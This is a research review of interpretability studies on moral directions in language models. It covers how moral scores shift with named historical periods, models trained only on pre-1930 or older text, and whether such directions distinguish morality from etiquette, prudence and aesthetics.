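A prompt can name a time as well as a place, but models seem to lean towards the present. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with successive waves of the World Values Survey, and its results suggest that the models match recent opinion more closely than older opinion. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests whether models date past changes in a country's values correctly and, as its title indicates, finds them unreliable. "Accurate in space" sounds more favourable than Eriksson and colleagues' findings, though a model could well place countries correctly on broad value scales and still misjudge how they differ on particular behaviours.

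These surveys go back only a few decades. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that putting examples of prose from an earlier period in the prompt did not make a current model write consistently in that period's style. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn that telling a model to adopt a period persona does not reliably keep out later knowledge. Models trained only on old text avoid this problem, but using them changes the training data, not just the prompt.

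The obvious test is to measure the moral scores of practices that people once accepted and now condemn, such as slavery, child labour, public execution and marital rape, with and without a named period. A few searches of the field's main preprint server found no such study, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest evidence concerns factual beliefs.

### Models that play historical figures

Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, such as Darwin and Herodotus, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character they collected 120 false statements that the character would probably have accepted ("era-believed") and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected ("era-false"). They scored both groups with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements.

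Because both groups are false today, a probe that tracked only present knowledge should treat them alike. The researchers measured any difference as a "protection gap":

protection gap = Δ(era-believed) − Δ(era-false)

Here Δ is the change in a group's average score when the model takes on the character. The subtraction matters because role-play generally lowers scores. If the average fell by 0.9 for era-believed statements and by 1.8 for era-false ones (invented numbers), the gap would be 0.9, even though neither group had moved closer to the probe's region for true statements.

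The gap was 0.86 when a prompt assigned the character and 0.93 after training on examples of the character's speech, and it was positive for every character. Role-play therefore affects a false statement differently depending on whether the character would have believed it. But the training hardly brought the false statements that the character would have believed closer to the true ones. When a challenger said that many experts disagreed, the model defended these false statements only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would have accepted.

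The probe can detect larger movements, so insensitivity alone doesn't explain the small one. When the researchers trained the same model on harmful medical advice instead, statements denying historical atrocities or praising their perpetrators moved 28% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. More intensive character training moved statements that people of the era believed about 12% of the way, and the model then defended them 62% of the time.

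This study covers only factual truth, and a model could treat moral claims differently. "Light travels through an aether" and "a man may own another man" were both acceptable opinions in some past society. Text about the aether usually explains why physicists abandoned the idea. Text about slavery contains moral argument, testimony and legal history, and a model might learn to vary its moral judgments with the setting more readily than its factual ones. Alternatively, moral scores could be more stable than factual ones if nearly every mention of slavery in training text comes with condemnation.

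### Knowing a norm and endorsing it

A model could know a norm without endorsing it, as an anthropologist can report a rule of dress without endorsing it. We can say that a model knows a norm if it can report that a society approves of an action, or if researchers can detect this in its activations. It endorses the action, in the limited sense used here, if the action lies on the approved side of the direction that underlies the model's own verdicts and advice.

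Most of the evidence from named countries concerns models' knowledge of local opinion. *EvalMORAAL* prompts models for what is acceptable "in that culture", so a model could score 0.90 and still rate as wrong much of what it reports as accepted. Ramezani and Xu's first wording is ambiguous, because "In [Country] getting a divorce is wrong" could be a report of local opinion or a judgement on divorces that happen there. Projecting "getting a divorce in [Country]" on MoralDirection has the same ambiguity. Even if the score changed in line with local opinion, the change could be in the reported opinion or in the judgement.

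Sturgeon and colleagues have some evidence that, for factual claims, a model represents what a character would believe separately from what is true. They trained a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, which differ in whether the character would accept them. The probe was right 95% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the direction for truth (a cosine similarity of −0.003). However, another AI model wrote the two sets of statements from different instructions, so the second probe may have picked up differences in style.

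A false claim in the prompt can also override correct information that a model has learned. Arif and colleagues named a country and added a false claim about its customs, for example that Indonesians open presents immediately. With the country alone, between 58% and 75% of the advice fitted the real custom. With the false claim added, the share fell to between 16% and 43%. In Llama 3.1 8B, preventing the rest of the model's computation from drawing on the words of the claim raised the share from 18% to 58%, about the same as when the prompt contained no claim. A prompt such as "In ancient Rome, where slavery was accepted, …" could raise a moral score in the same way, by supplying the approval that the experiment is supposed to detect.

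To separate a model's own moral verdicts from its representation of a society's verdicts, researchers would need two directions. They could derive one from moral judgements that mention no society, and the other from judgements attributed to a society, such as "Romans approved of owning slaves", chosen so that the society's verdict often differs from today's. They could then add each direction to the model's activations. If the model uses the first direction for its own verdicts, adding it should change the advice the model gives a user. Adding the second should change what the model reports about Roman opinion but not its advice.

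### The missing experiment on historical practices

A moral version of the role-play study needs four groups of actions, two whose moral status has changed and two whose status has not. Each action is scored with and without a named place and period.

| Verdict then | Verdict now | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Condemned | owning slaves, sending small children to work in mines |
| Condemned | Condemned | murdering a neighbour, betraying a friend |
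| Condemned | Accepted | lending money at interest, cremating the dead |
| Accepted | Accepted | feeding a hungry guest, keeping a promise |

The period has to suit the practice. Lending at interest and cremation were offences in much of medieval Christian Europe but normal in ancient Rome, where slavery would be the better test. The constant actions serve as controls, as the era-false statements did, and need the same periods. Let δ be an action's score with the period named minus its score without it. The two comparisons are then

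G₁ = average δ(once accepted, now condemned) − average δ(always condemned)

G₂ = average δ(once condemned, now accepted) − average δ(always accepted)

In the following example, which uses invented scores, extra words pull every score slightly towards zero, as a longer phrase might.

| Action | No period | Period named | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning slaves | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Murdering a neighbour | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
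| Lending money at interest | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Feeding a hungry guest | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

G₁ is 0.4 and G₂ is −0.4. The general pull towards zero cancels out because each practice has a control with the same starting score. Any fixed effect of the period's name also cancels out. For example, the word "medieval" may sound unpleasant, but that would lower all the scores by the same amount.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
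|---|---|
| G₁ and G₂ both near zero | The direction ignores the named period. This fits word pleasantness, shared norms and a dominant present-day convention. |
| G₁ positive, G₂ negative | The score follows the norms of the named society, through either knowledge or endorsement. |
| G₁ positive, G₂ near zero | The score is more lenient towards the past without adopting its prohibitions. |
| G₁ negative | Modern criticism of the period makes the practice look worse, as when people mention Roman slavery mainly to condemn it. |

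The first result would also fit a direction that tracks moral correctness, because no test of this kind can separate moral correctness from today's consensus. The third result has a parallel in the role-play study. There, prompts and ordinary character training kept the scores of falsehoods a character believed from dropping, but did not lower the scores of truths the character would have rejected any more than those of other truths.

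The second result would be the most interesting and the hardest to interpret. The model's knowledge of Roman opinion could produce it, so researchers would have to repeat the measurement with the separate direction for attributed approval. Differences in circumstances could also produce it. Someone who thinks morality is the same in every century could still judge a loan to a starving peasant differently from a loan to a company, so the phrases would have to state who lends to whom and what happens if the borrower can't pay.

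Labelling the practices is also difficult, because "accepted" usually means accepted by those who made the laws and wrote the books. Enslaved people did not accept slavery, and some of their contemporaries condemned it. Historians would need to label each practice for a particular place and period and leave out those that were already in serious dispute. Old text could help check their labels. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) describes a way to trace how the moral associations of words such as "slavery" changed in writing from successive periods.

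## What happens when a model is trained on text from earlier centuries?

A model trained only on English text from before 1930 gives the opposite answer from a present-day model to many contested moral questions. This is fairly good evidence that a model's moral answers depend on the age of its training text. It is weaker evidence about moral directions, because the researchers compared the models' answers, not their activations. A 2020 study did score moral phrases after training on old books, but most of the shifts it reports are hard to tell from noise.

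### The Moral Choice Machine

The Darmstadt group's first moral score was simpler than MoralDirection. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, put an action into a question, such as "Should I kill people?", and wrote two opposite answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". A sentence encoder supplied one vector for each of the three. The score is the difference between two cosine similarities:

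score = cos(**q**, **a**) − cos(**q**, **b**)

Here **q** is the question, **a** the "yes" answer and **b** the "no" answer, so a positive score means the question is closer to "yes". The final score is the average over ten forms of the question, which are much like MoralDirection's templates.

This score also uses moral directions. If we scale all three vectors to length 1, each cosine is just a projection, and the formula becomes

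score = **q** · (**a** − **b**)

Each form of the question therefore has its own direction, running from its "no" answer to its "yes" answer. The wording of the answers determines this direction, whereas MoralDirection computes its direction from the spread of the verbs.

The group used the Universal Sentence Encoder, which was trained on present-day sources such as forums, news pages and Wikipedia. Its scores had problems even without any old text. "Eat animal products" scored −0.061, lower than "harm people" (−0.058) and "kill people" (−0.047), and "marry a man" tied with "kill people". Adding pleasant words also raised the score of a bad act. "Harm good people" scored −0.035, and "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.019. No society thinks that harming people is better if they are lovely, so this score must partly measure how pleasant the words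 are.

### Retraining on old books

To study the past, Schramowski and colleagues retrained the encoder separately on seven collections of English text. Three contained digitised books from the British Library, and three contained Reuters news from 1987, 1996–97 and 2008–09. The seventh combined religious books, including the Bible and the Quran, with the constitutions of 193 countries. The encoder's main training task was to predict the sentences before and after a given one. The researchers then scored the same actions with each retrained encoder and ranked them from 1 (most approved) to 125.

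The earliest books are from 1510–1600 according to the description of the data but from 1510–1699 according to the results, so readers can't tell whether the collection includes books from the seventeenth century.

Some of the results look like historical changes in moral attitudes. Marrying and becoming a good parent ranked very high in the two older news collections and lower in the news from 2008–09, where going to work and going to school ranked near the top. Eating meat and other animal products lost approval over the same period. "Divorce my wife" fell from 28th in eighteenth-century books to 123rd in nineteenth-century books.

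Other results make no sense as a record of past morals. The five most approved actions in the earliest books include "torture myself" and "torture my friend", while "drink water" and "eat vegetables" are among the five least approved. The most approved action in the eighteenth-century books is "divorce a rich wife", although a full divorce in England then required an act of Parliament. In the religious and constitutional texts, "be moral" ranks 121st, far below "kill people" at 67th.

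| Action | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill people | 75 | 98 | 122 | 123 | 84 |
| Steal money | 103 | 104 | 112 | 122 | 101 |
| Be moral | 19 | 32 | 113 | 68 | 53 |
| Become a good parent | 26 | 75 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Go to church | 110 | 73 | 57 | 19 | 27 |
| Divorce my wife | 47 | 28 | 123 | 115 | 125 |
| Divorce my husband | 37 | 34 | 124 | 113 | 119 |

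### How much of the drift is noise?

"Kill people" can serve as a control, because English-speaking society did not approve of killing in general at any point in these centuries. Any movement in its rank must come from something other than a change of attitude. It fell 47 places over the three periods of books, then rose 39 places between the last two news collections. A contested action has to move much further than this before we can treat its movement as moral change. "Become a good parent", which the researchers say lost importance in the later news, moved only eight places.

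Divorce appears to pass this test. "Divorce my wife" fell by 95 places between the eighteenth- and nineteenth-century books, while "kill people" fell by 24. But other controls moved almost as far as divorce did. "Be moral" fell by 81 places and "become a good parent" rose by 72, although people presumably approved of both throughout. If we take the first four actions in the table as controls, their typical movement between these two centuries (the root mean square) is

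√( (24² + 8² + 81² + 72²) / 4 ) ≈ 56 places

The shift for divorce is therefore about 1.7 times as large as the typical noise, which is suggestive at best. "Divorce my wife" ranks last in the news from 2008–09, although English-speaking countries accepted divorce far more widely then than in Victorian times. If the score followed convention, it should have risen again by then. News stories that mention divorce alongside quarrels and lawsuits would explain the low rank better.

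"Go to church" rose from 110th in the earliest books, which date from a time when English law fined people for staying away, to 19th in news from the 1990s, the opposite of the expected change. The fall in approval of meat is also unconvincing. In the 2008–09 news, "eat bread" scored −0.031 and "eat animal products" scored −0.034, so eating in general scored low.

Many of the actions never occur in the training text, which probably adds noise to the scores. The 1987 news has only about 107,000 sentences and does not contain the verb "divorce", yet "divorce my wife" is still ranked 123rd there. For four of the five most approved actions in that collection, the verb and its context never appear together within two consecutive sentences. These scores can only come from the underlying modern encoder or from indirect effects of retraining on its other vectors. The researchers marked such cases,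 observed that scores changed whether or not an action occurred, and left the explanation to later work. Words that do occur can also mislead, since "parent" on a business newswire often means a company.

Retraining also moved the zero point. After retraining on the religious and constitutional texts, every action scored above zero, even "be an evil person" (0.029). Only the ranks are comparable between collections, and an action's rank can change just because the scores of other actions changed.

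One result suggests that the scores are fairly stable. When the researchers retrained the encoder separately on each decade of the nineteenth-century books, by far the largest collection at about 231 million sentences, phrases about marriage kept the same order throughout. This could mean that large collections give reliable scores, or only that every decade's version started from the same modern encoder. Retraining on random halves of one collection would have measured the noise directly. If "kill people" moved by 40 places between two halves of the same century's books, a movement of 40 places between centuries would not be evidence of a real difference.

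### The word "slavery", decade by decade

Fitting separate word vectors to each decade's text avoids the modern encoder. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had fitted to Google's collection of English books for each decade from 1800 to 1999. Those researchers had also rotated the decades' vector spaces into alignment so that a word's positions in different decades could be compared.

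The method starts from a psychologists' dictionary of words for virtues and vices. It averages the vectors in each group to get two centres, then measures the distance from a word to each centre, d₊ for virtue and d₋ for vice:

P(virtue) = exp(−d₊) / ( exp(−d₊) + exp(−d₋) )

For example, a word at a distance of 1.0 from virtue and 1.5 from vice gets a probability of 0.62. Similar calculations estimate whether a word is morally relevant and which of ten categories, such as fairness or betrayal, it is closest to.

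"Slavery" was on the border between virtue and vice at the start of the nineteenth century and moved steadily into vice, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved from vice, where it was associated with subversion, to virtue, where it was associated with fairness. However, the paper's list of words that changed most contradicts this by giving respect for authority as the early category for "democracy". "Gay" was morally irrelevant until recent decades.

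The trajectory of "gay" accurately tracks the word's use but gives a misleading picture of attitudes toward homosexuality. The word came to mean homosexual only in the 1930s, and nineteenth-century law condemned homosexual acts under other names, so a method that follows one word through time misses that condemnation. "Slavery" is a better case because the word's meaning changed less, but defenders of the practice often preferred milder terms, such as "servitude" or "our peculiar institution". If critics used "slavery" more often than defenders did, its vector would overstate how widely people condemned the practice.

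Xie and colleagues checked the method in three ways. First, they left each of the dictionary's own words out of the averages in turn and tested whether the method could classify it as virtue or vice. Using vectors from the 1990s, it classified 90% of the words correctly. Second, they compared the method's scores with people's ratings of how pleasant about 12,000 words are, and found a correlation of 0.43. They had expected only partial agreement, since "dessert" is pleasant without being moral. The modest correlation suggests that the method measures more than pleasantness, though noise would also lower it. Third, the scores roughly matched answers in the Pew survey, though the comparison covered only eight topics. The ratings and the survey both come from living people, so they can't show that the method works on text from the 1820s.

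The probability that "democracy" belongs with the virtues rose by about 0.003 per decade, or 0.06 over two centuries. The probability for "cheerfulness," a useful control, fell by slightly more, and both trends were statistically significant. A slow change in how writers use such words seems a more likely cause of that fall than growing disapproval of cheerfulness, and it could also account for part of the other trends.

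The words that define the centres have also changed in meaning. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, criticise earlier studies, including Xie's, for assuming that moral words kept their meanings. Two hundred years ago "discrimination" meant telling things apart, and now it usually means unjust treatment. If that word helps to define the centre for vice, the centre for 1820 includes a word that was then neutral or even a compliment. Ramezani and colleagues kept their centres fixed at their 1990s positions. This keeps the scale constant, but it measures how close old words are to modern moral ideas rather than what people thought of them at the time.

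### Modern models with old text added

Word vectors can't represent a phrase such as "divorce a cruel husband", but language models can. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made 18 historical models by further training Llama 3, a modern model, each on text from a single century. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they made one model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. They asked the models thousands of questions about moral dilemmas, moral concerns and worldviews, and turned the answers into scores on 19 dimensions.

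The models generally differed more on worldviews when their centuries were further apart, but the models for all nine centuries scored similarly on moral concerns such as care and loyalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic aspects of morality have been fairly stable through history, which would fit a direction that tracks shared norms. But all of these models started with Llama 3's modern training, which would make their answers similar even if people in the thirteenth century had disagreed with us completely. The researchers acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical values.

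Their cleaning process probably made this worse. Before training, they used another modern model, Mistral-7B, to correct scanning errors and translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. The thirteenth-century model was therefore trained partly on a modern model's paraphrase. It answered a question about God and the King with "the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like an encyclopedia than a medieval subject. Some of the dates are also doubtful. One sample text, dated 1269, is an English edition of a Franciscan allegory that opens with a modern transcriber's note.

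Underwood and colleagues tested more directly whether further training makes a modern model write as people did in the past. They trained GPT-4o-mini on passages from books of 1905–1914 and showed expert readers four answers to each question, one of them from a real book. The readers picked the real passage 56% of the time and the retrained model's answer 30% of the time. An automatic dating program could not distinguish the retrained model's style from the period's, so the readers probably noticed something subtler, such as an attitude or a fact. Old attitudes were also hard to judge. In an earlier round, experts had to decide whether single passages were plausible for 1914, and the researchers describe them wondering "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough". The researchers tentatively conclude that a reliable historical model may have to start from period text alone.

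### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained language models from scratch on text from earlier centuries. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, one of the largest, in 2026. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a set of small Polish models.

| Model | Training text | Parameters |
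|---|---|---|
| Talkie | English published before 1930, 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English from 1700 to 1913, 54 billion tokens | 7.2 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish from 1800 to 1918, about 7 billion tokens | up to 0.35 billion |

These models reproduce some attitudes of their periods. Kocur warns that the Polish models produce antisemitic statements. The most useful evidence on contested moral questions comes from a September 2026 study at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Yakura and colleagues mainly tested whether talking to Talkie changes people's beliefs about the past, but they had to collect its moral verdicts to prepare the experiment.

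They chose 12 questions from old opinion polls, on topics such as contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and paid work for married women. They rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence with no moral words and sampled 25 completions, each giving a one-word verdict and then a reason. Talkie judged interracial marriage to be "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage", and hitting a misbehaving child to be "justifiable", though its verdicts on hitting a child were mixed.

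Talkie and GPT-5.5, the present-day model in the study, took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 questions. We would expect this if verdicts follow the conventions of the people who wrote the training text. But the researchers chose contested questions, including four from a list of those on which American opinion had shifted most, so the figure doesn't apply to moral questions in general. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in nearly a third of its first answers, and the researchers then made it choose. Some of the disagreement may also come from the later training GPT-5.5's developers gave it, rather than from the newer text.

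Yakura and colleagues also checked Talkie's verdicts against the oldest available poll results. Eight of the questions came from early Gallup polls, and Talkie agreed with the majority on five of them. This is weak support, because coin tosses would match the majority on at least five of the eight 36% of the time. The question on abortion is also a poor comparison, since the 1962 poll question was about a specific case, while the sentence given to Talkie was general. Without it, Talkie agreed with the majority on five of seven questions, and chance would do at least as well 23% of the time.

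The researchers treat the agreement as evidence about the model's "voice" and don't present it as a test of what people believed in 1930. Gallup's polls began in 1935 and some of these questions date from the 1960s, so they record the views of a later public. The researchers also say that talking to such a model cannot establish what a historical population believed.

### Measuring a moral direction in a historical model

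The Max Planck study and ProgressGym both drew their conclusions about values from models' answers. Researchers would need to look at activations to find out what a moral direction tracks, and Talkie makes this practical because anyone can download it. Its developers also released a second model with the same architecture and training budget, trained on contemporary web text. Comparing these two models would avoid the differences in size and design that complicate the comparison with GPT-5.5.

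A researcher could compute a moral direction in each twin from the same consensus items, such as murder and helping a neighbour, and check that new consensus items get similar scores in both. They could then score contested items, such as a married woman taking a job. If the twins' scores differed in line with opinion before 1930, this would be evidence that the directions track convention rather than word pleasantness.

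The model versions without chat training would be the better choice. Luo and colleagues point out that developers of historical models usually rely on modern models for chat training, which can bring in modern language and assumptions. For TypewriterLM, they allowed only answers built from words in a pre-1913 source text, though a modern model helped write some of the questions.

Talkie's training text is too recent for a test on slavery, since it runs to 1930, decades after Britain and the United States abolished slavery. A better model would be trained only on text from before the late eighteenth century, when organised abolitionism began, but far less of that text exists. Most of TypewriterLM's training text comes from the nineteenth century, although the collection starts in 1700.

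### What old text can and cannot represent

A model trained on historical text reflects the people who could write, publish and have their work preserved. Yakura and colleagues describe such a model as an extension of the surviving record, which over-represents literate people with ties to institutions. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. If its moral direction tracks a convention, it would be that of writers whose books Harvard collected, and farm workers or servants may not have shared it.

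Scanning errors add noise. Kocur corrected a sample of Polish passages by hand and found errors in 0.68% of the characters where the text was legible, but 45% of the passages were too damaged to correct. In English books from before about 1800, printers often used a long "s" that scanning software reads as "f", so "sin" can become "fin", and errors like this could hide words that carry moral judgement.

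Later text can also get into the training data. TypewriterLM produced information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because library catalogues sometimes date a journal by its first issue and the filter let later volumes through. Talkie can name the American president of 1936. In Luo and colleagues' test, the models correctly described fewer than 1% of later events. But a stray article about civil rights would bring in later social values as well as later facts, and Luo and colleagues warn that the values are harder to detect.

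Historical models are also less capable than modern ones. On simple school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43% and Talkie 56%, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either. Weak models misread phrases, as the comparison between languages showed. Part of the gap in scores arises because the tests use modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Moral phrases for a historical model should therefore use the wording of its period.

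Finally, old text includes writing by the period's critics. Abolitionists published widely in the decades before the American Civil War, and *Uncle Tom's Cabin* appeared in 1852. A model trained on text up to 1860 could have learned from such writing to score slavery as wrong.

Researchers could measure the critics' influence by changing the training text. Underwood and colleagues suggest training models with and without a particular group of writers, such as the novelists who may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. Researchers could do the same with abolitionist writing, although some of its arguments would remain because defenders of slavery quoted their opponents. If removing abolitionist writing changed the score for slavery from negative to positive, the direction would be tracking the balance of opinion in the text. If the score stayed negative, researchers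 would still have to check whether the word "slavery" was responsible, by describing the practice in neutral terms, such as buying a labourer and keeping his children.

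## Does the direction separate morality from other norms?

Present evidence suggests that the parts of a language model that produce moral verdicts mostly serve other kinds of evaluation too. Models also represent whether a matter concerns morality, manners or prudence, but this information affects the verdict only slightly. A moral direction may therefore track approval in general. If so, its scores could differ between two cultures because they have different manners or face different dangers, even if their morals are the same.

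### Turiel's question

The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued in the 1980s that people distinguish moral rules from other rules, starting in early childhood. Children say that it is wrong to hit a classmate and also wrong to call a teacher by her first name. An interviewer then asks whether each act would still be wrong at a school where the teachers allowed it, or in a country with no rule against it. Children typically answer that using the first name would be fine, but hitting would still be wrong. They also give different reasons, citing the school's rule for the first name and the victim's pain for hitting.

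Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, summarise the standard finding that people judge harmful acts to be serious, wrong everywhere and wrong whatever the authorities say. Psychologists have held that this pattern appears in all cultures. Seriousness alone doesn't define the moral/conventional distinction, because people regard some breaches of convention as worse than some minor moral offences.

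*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) tested Turiel's account with acts that are offensive but have no victim, such as cleaning one's toilet with a flag. The participants were 360 adults and children of high and low social status in Brazil and the United States. Students at elite universities treated the acts as matters of convention or personal preference, as the account predicts. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them morally, and their judgments depended more on how they felt about the act than on whether they thought it was harmful. Haidt later noted that social class within each country made much more difference than nationality. The boundary between morality and convention therefore varies between groups, and a model trained largely on the writing of educated people may draw it where they do.

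Kelly and colleagues objected that almost all the evidence came from harms that young children might do to each other in a schoolyard. They ran an internet study with a much wider range of harms and report that the standard pattern did not appear. When asked about an officer who whips a drunken sailor, participants were much more willing to accept the whipping if it took place 300 years ago, when it was a common punishment, than if it took place today.

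Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza replied with a modified version of the study that also asked for participants' reasons. They argued that people do treat a harm as wrong everywhere if they also see it as an injustice or a violation of rights. Their reply supports a narrower version of Turiel's claim, but it makes his question less useful as a neutral test, because researchers must first find out which harms people consider unjust. Stich, Fessler and Kelly responded in *On the Morality of Harm*.

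Emotion could also explain part of the pattern. *Harm, Affect and the Moral/Conventional Distinction: Revisited* describes the philosopher Shaun Nichols's theory that people treat a rule as moral when they both hold the rule and have a strong feeling against breaking it. In *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture*, Kelly and Stich explain another account, by Sripada and Stich, in which people have innate mechanisms for learning norms from their community. If morality is only one use of a general capacity for norms, we might expect a model trained on human writing to be organised in the same way.

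### Verdicts on theft, tents and hedges

Liga and colleagues tested this in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A model might complete the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with a word like "justified" or "wrong". They note that a component of the model that affects this answer could be responding to the moral subject matter, the request to judge someone's conduct, or the word "morally".

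To separate morality from other norms, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227.

| Standard | Pairs | Example | Better / worse wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | … a crying child at the playground | comforting / mocking |
| Prudence | 37 | … the tent before the first camping trip | inspecting / forgetting |
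| Etiquette | 22 | … the host on arriving at a party | greeting / avoiding |
| Aesthetics | 24 | … the hedges outside a historic mansion | trimming / hacking |
| Evidence | 24 | … a surprising statistic before citing it | verifying / trusting |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | the harvest after a season of … | steady rain / severe drought |

On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators' moral ratings averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs for the other four standards. Each phrase appeared in two prompts, followed by "is morally" in one and by "is" alone in the other. Both prompts began with two example sentences about a sunny day and a flat tyre. The model's verdict was the total probability it assigned to 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus the total for 14 disapproving ones.

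The components under test were attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced the output of one head with its output for the better phrase, and recorded how far the verdict moved. They repeated this for every head and then calculated each head's share of the movement:

share of head h = |effect of h| / Σ |effect of each head|

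In an earlier search, the researchers had picked the ten heads in each model that looked most specific to morality. On the new pairs, they divided these heads' average share of the movement for moral pairs by their average share for the other four standards. For example, if the ten heads accounted for 30% of the movement on moral pairs and 15% on the others, the ratio would be 2.

The actual ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The heads that had seemed most specific to morality were just as involved in verdicts about tents and hedges. They were not specific to norms either, since without the word "morally" their share was the same for the four non-moral standards as for phrases about someone winning or losing a raffle, which don't judge anyone's conduct.

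The heads had looked moral before because of the choice of comparison. In one small Llama model, the average head had an effect 2.25 times as large on moral pairs as on descriptive pairs with different endings and answer words. When the researchers compared moral pairs with non-moral norms in the same format, the ratio fell to 1.03. Researchers who compare moral sentences only with neutral ones could easily mistake general evaluation for morality.

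When the prompt contained "morally", replacing the ten heads' output with its average typically removed 23% of a model's preference for the better moral phrase and 28% of its preference for the better phrase under other norms. The effect also appeared in 400 sentences that the researchers did not write, taken from the ETHICS benchmark. Half described acceptable acts, such as training a dog to shake hands, and half described unacceptable ones, such as smothering a baby. Removing the heads took away 37% to 39% of the difference between the two groups, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

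Liga and colleagues computed a moral direction by subtracting a model's average activation for morally worse phrases from its average for better ones. They then computed a second direction in the same way from non-moral norms, using phrases about tents, party hosts and hedges, for example. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the non-moral direction to the activations made all 14 models judge phrases of every kind more favourably. Researchers can therefore make a direction very like a moral one from non-moral norms.

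This may be consistent with Cho and colleagues' finding that grammatical errors did not move sentences on their moral direction, although the two seem to conflict. A direction could track how good the described events are, regardless of how well the sentence is written, and a badly cut hedge is a flaw in what the sentence describes.

### What the models know about the standard

Models can nevertheless identify which standard applies. Liga and colleagues gave them five examples, then had them complete sentences of the form "[phrase] is a matter of". In 81% to 92% of cases, the most probable of the five standards matched the annotators' choice, where guessing would give 20%.

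The researchers also compared pairs that differ only in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on activations from the main pairs picked out the moral version in 90% of these comparisons. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the model's preference for the better act was clearly stronger when other people bore the consequences, and it was never clearly weaker.

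This information has little effect on the models' verdicts. In the eight smallest models, the researchers removed or replaced the direction associated with words for morality. The preference for the better moral phrase fell by 2% to 11%, and in seven of the eight it fell more than the preferences for other kinds of phrase. Adding the direction from non-moral norms to moral ones made models more likely to call a matter moral, but it lowered their evaluations of every kind of phrase. Models evidently represent whether something is a moral matter differently from whether it is right.

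Some directions that look moral respond mainly to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The directions that separated moral prompts from neutral ones were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for prompts about cruelty, and nearly inactive when "morally" was absent.

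The evidence has limits. The main tests used short English phrases and read each model's verdict from evaluative words. When the models had to choose between two options labelled A and B instead, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models. None of the models was as large as today's leading ones.

### Three studies that find separate moral structure

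Other researchers have reported structure specific to morality, or to kinds of morality. Yu and colleagues ran the test closest to Turiel's contrast. For each of five moral concerns, they computed a direction from about 200 short scenes of moral violations and a similar number of scenes of social norm violations. They projected Reddit posts onto these directions. In all seven base models (those without later training as assistants), posts about each concern tended to score higher than comparison posts.

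The separation was modest. In a typical base model, a post about authority scored above a comparison post about 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty about 56%, where chance is 50%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer separated the posts best. It is also unclear whether the comparison posts are about social norms, because the paper calls them "Social Norm" posts in some places and "non-moral" in others. If they simply have no moral content, the Reddit test does not show that the directions separate morality from convention.

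Yu and colleagues checked whether the moral scenes were simply more unpleasant than the breaches of social norms, using a program that rates the sentiment of text from −1 to 1. The average was −0.07 for scenes about harm and 0.01 for breaches of social norms, so they consider a shared negative tone an unlikely explanation. However, a program that rates the average scene of cruelty as nearly neutral is probably failing to detect what is unpleasant about it. For example, one scene has a boy "chuckling" at an amputee, and the program may treat "chuckling" as positive. The two groups may also differ in seriousness, which would be enough to separate them.

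We can accept this result in full without contradicting Liga and colleagues' findings. Both groups of scenes describe violations, so a direction from one group to the other represents the kind of violation, not whether an act is good or bad.

Reblitz-Richardson draws the stronger conclusion that his six moral probes share a component that is specific to morality, relative to six non-moral probes. The average cosine similarity between the directions of the moral probes was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral probes.

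For k directions of length 1 with an average cosine similarity of c, the largest shared component accounts for a fraction of about

(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

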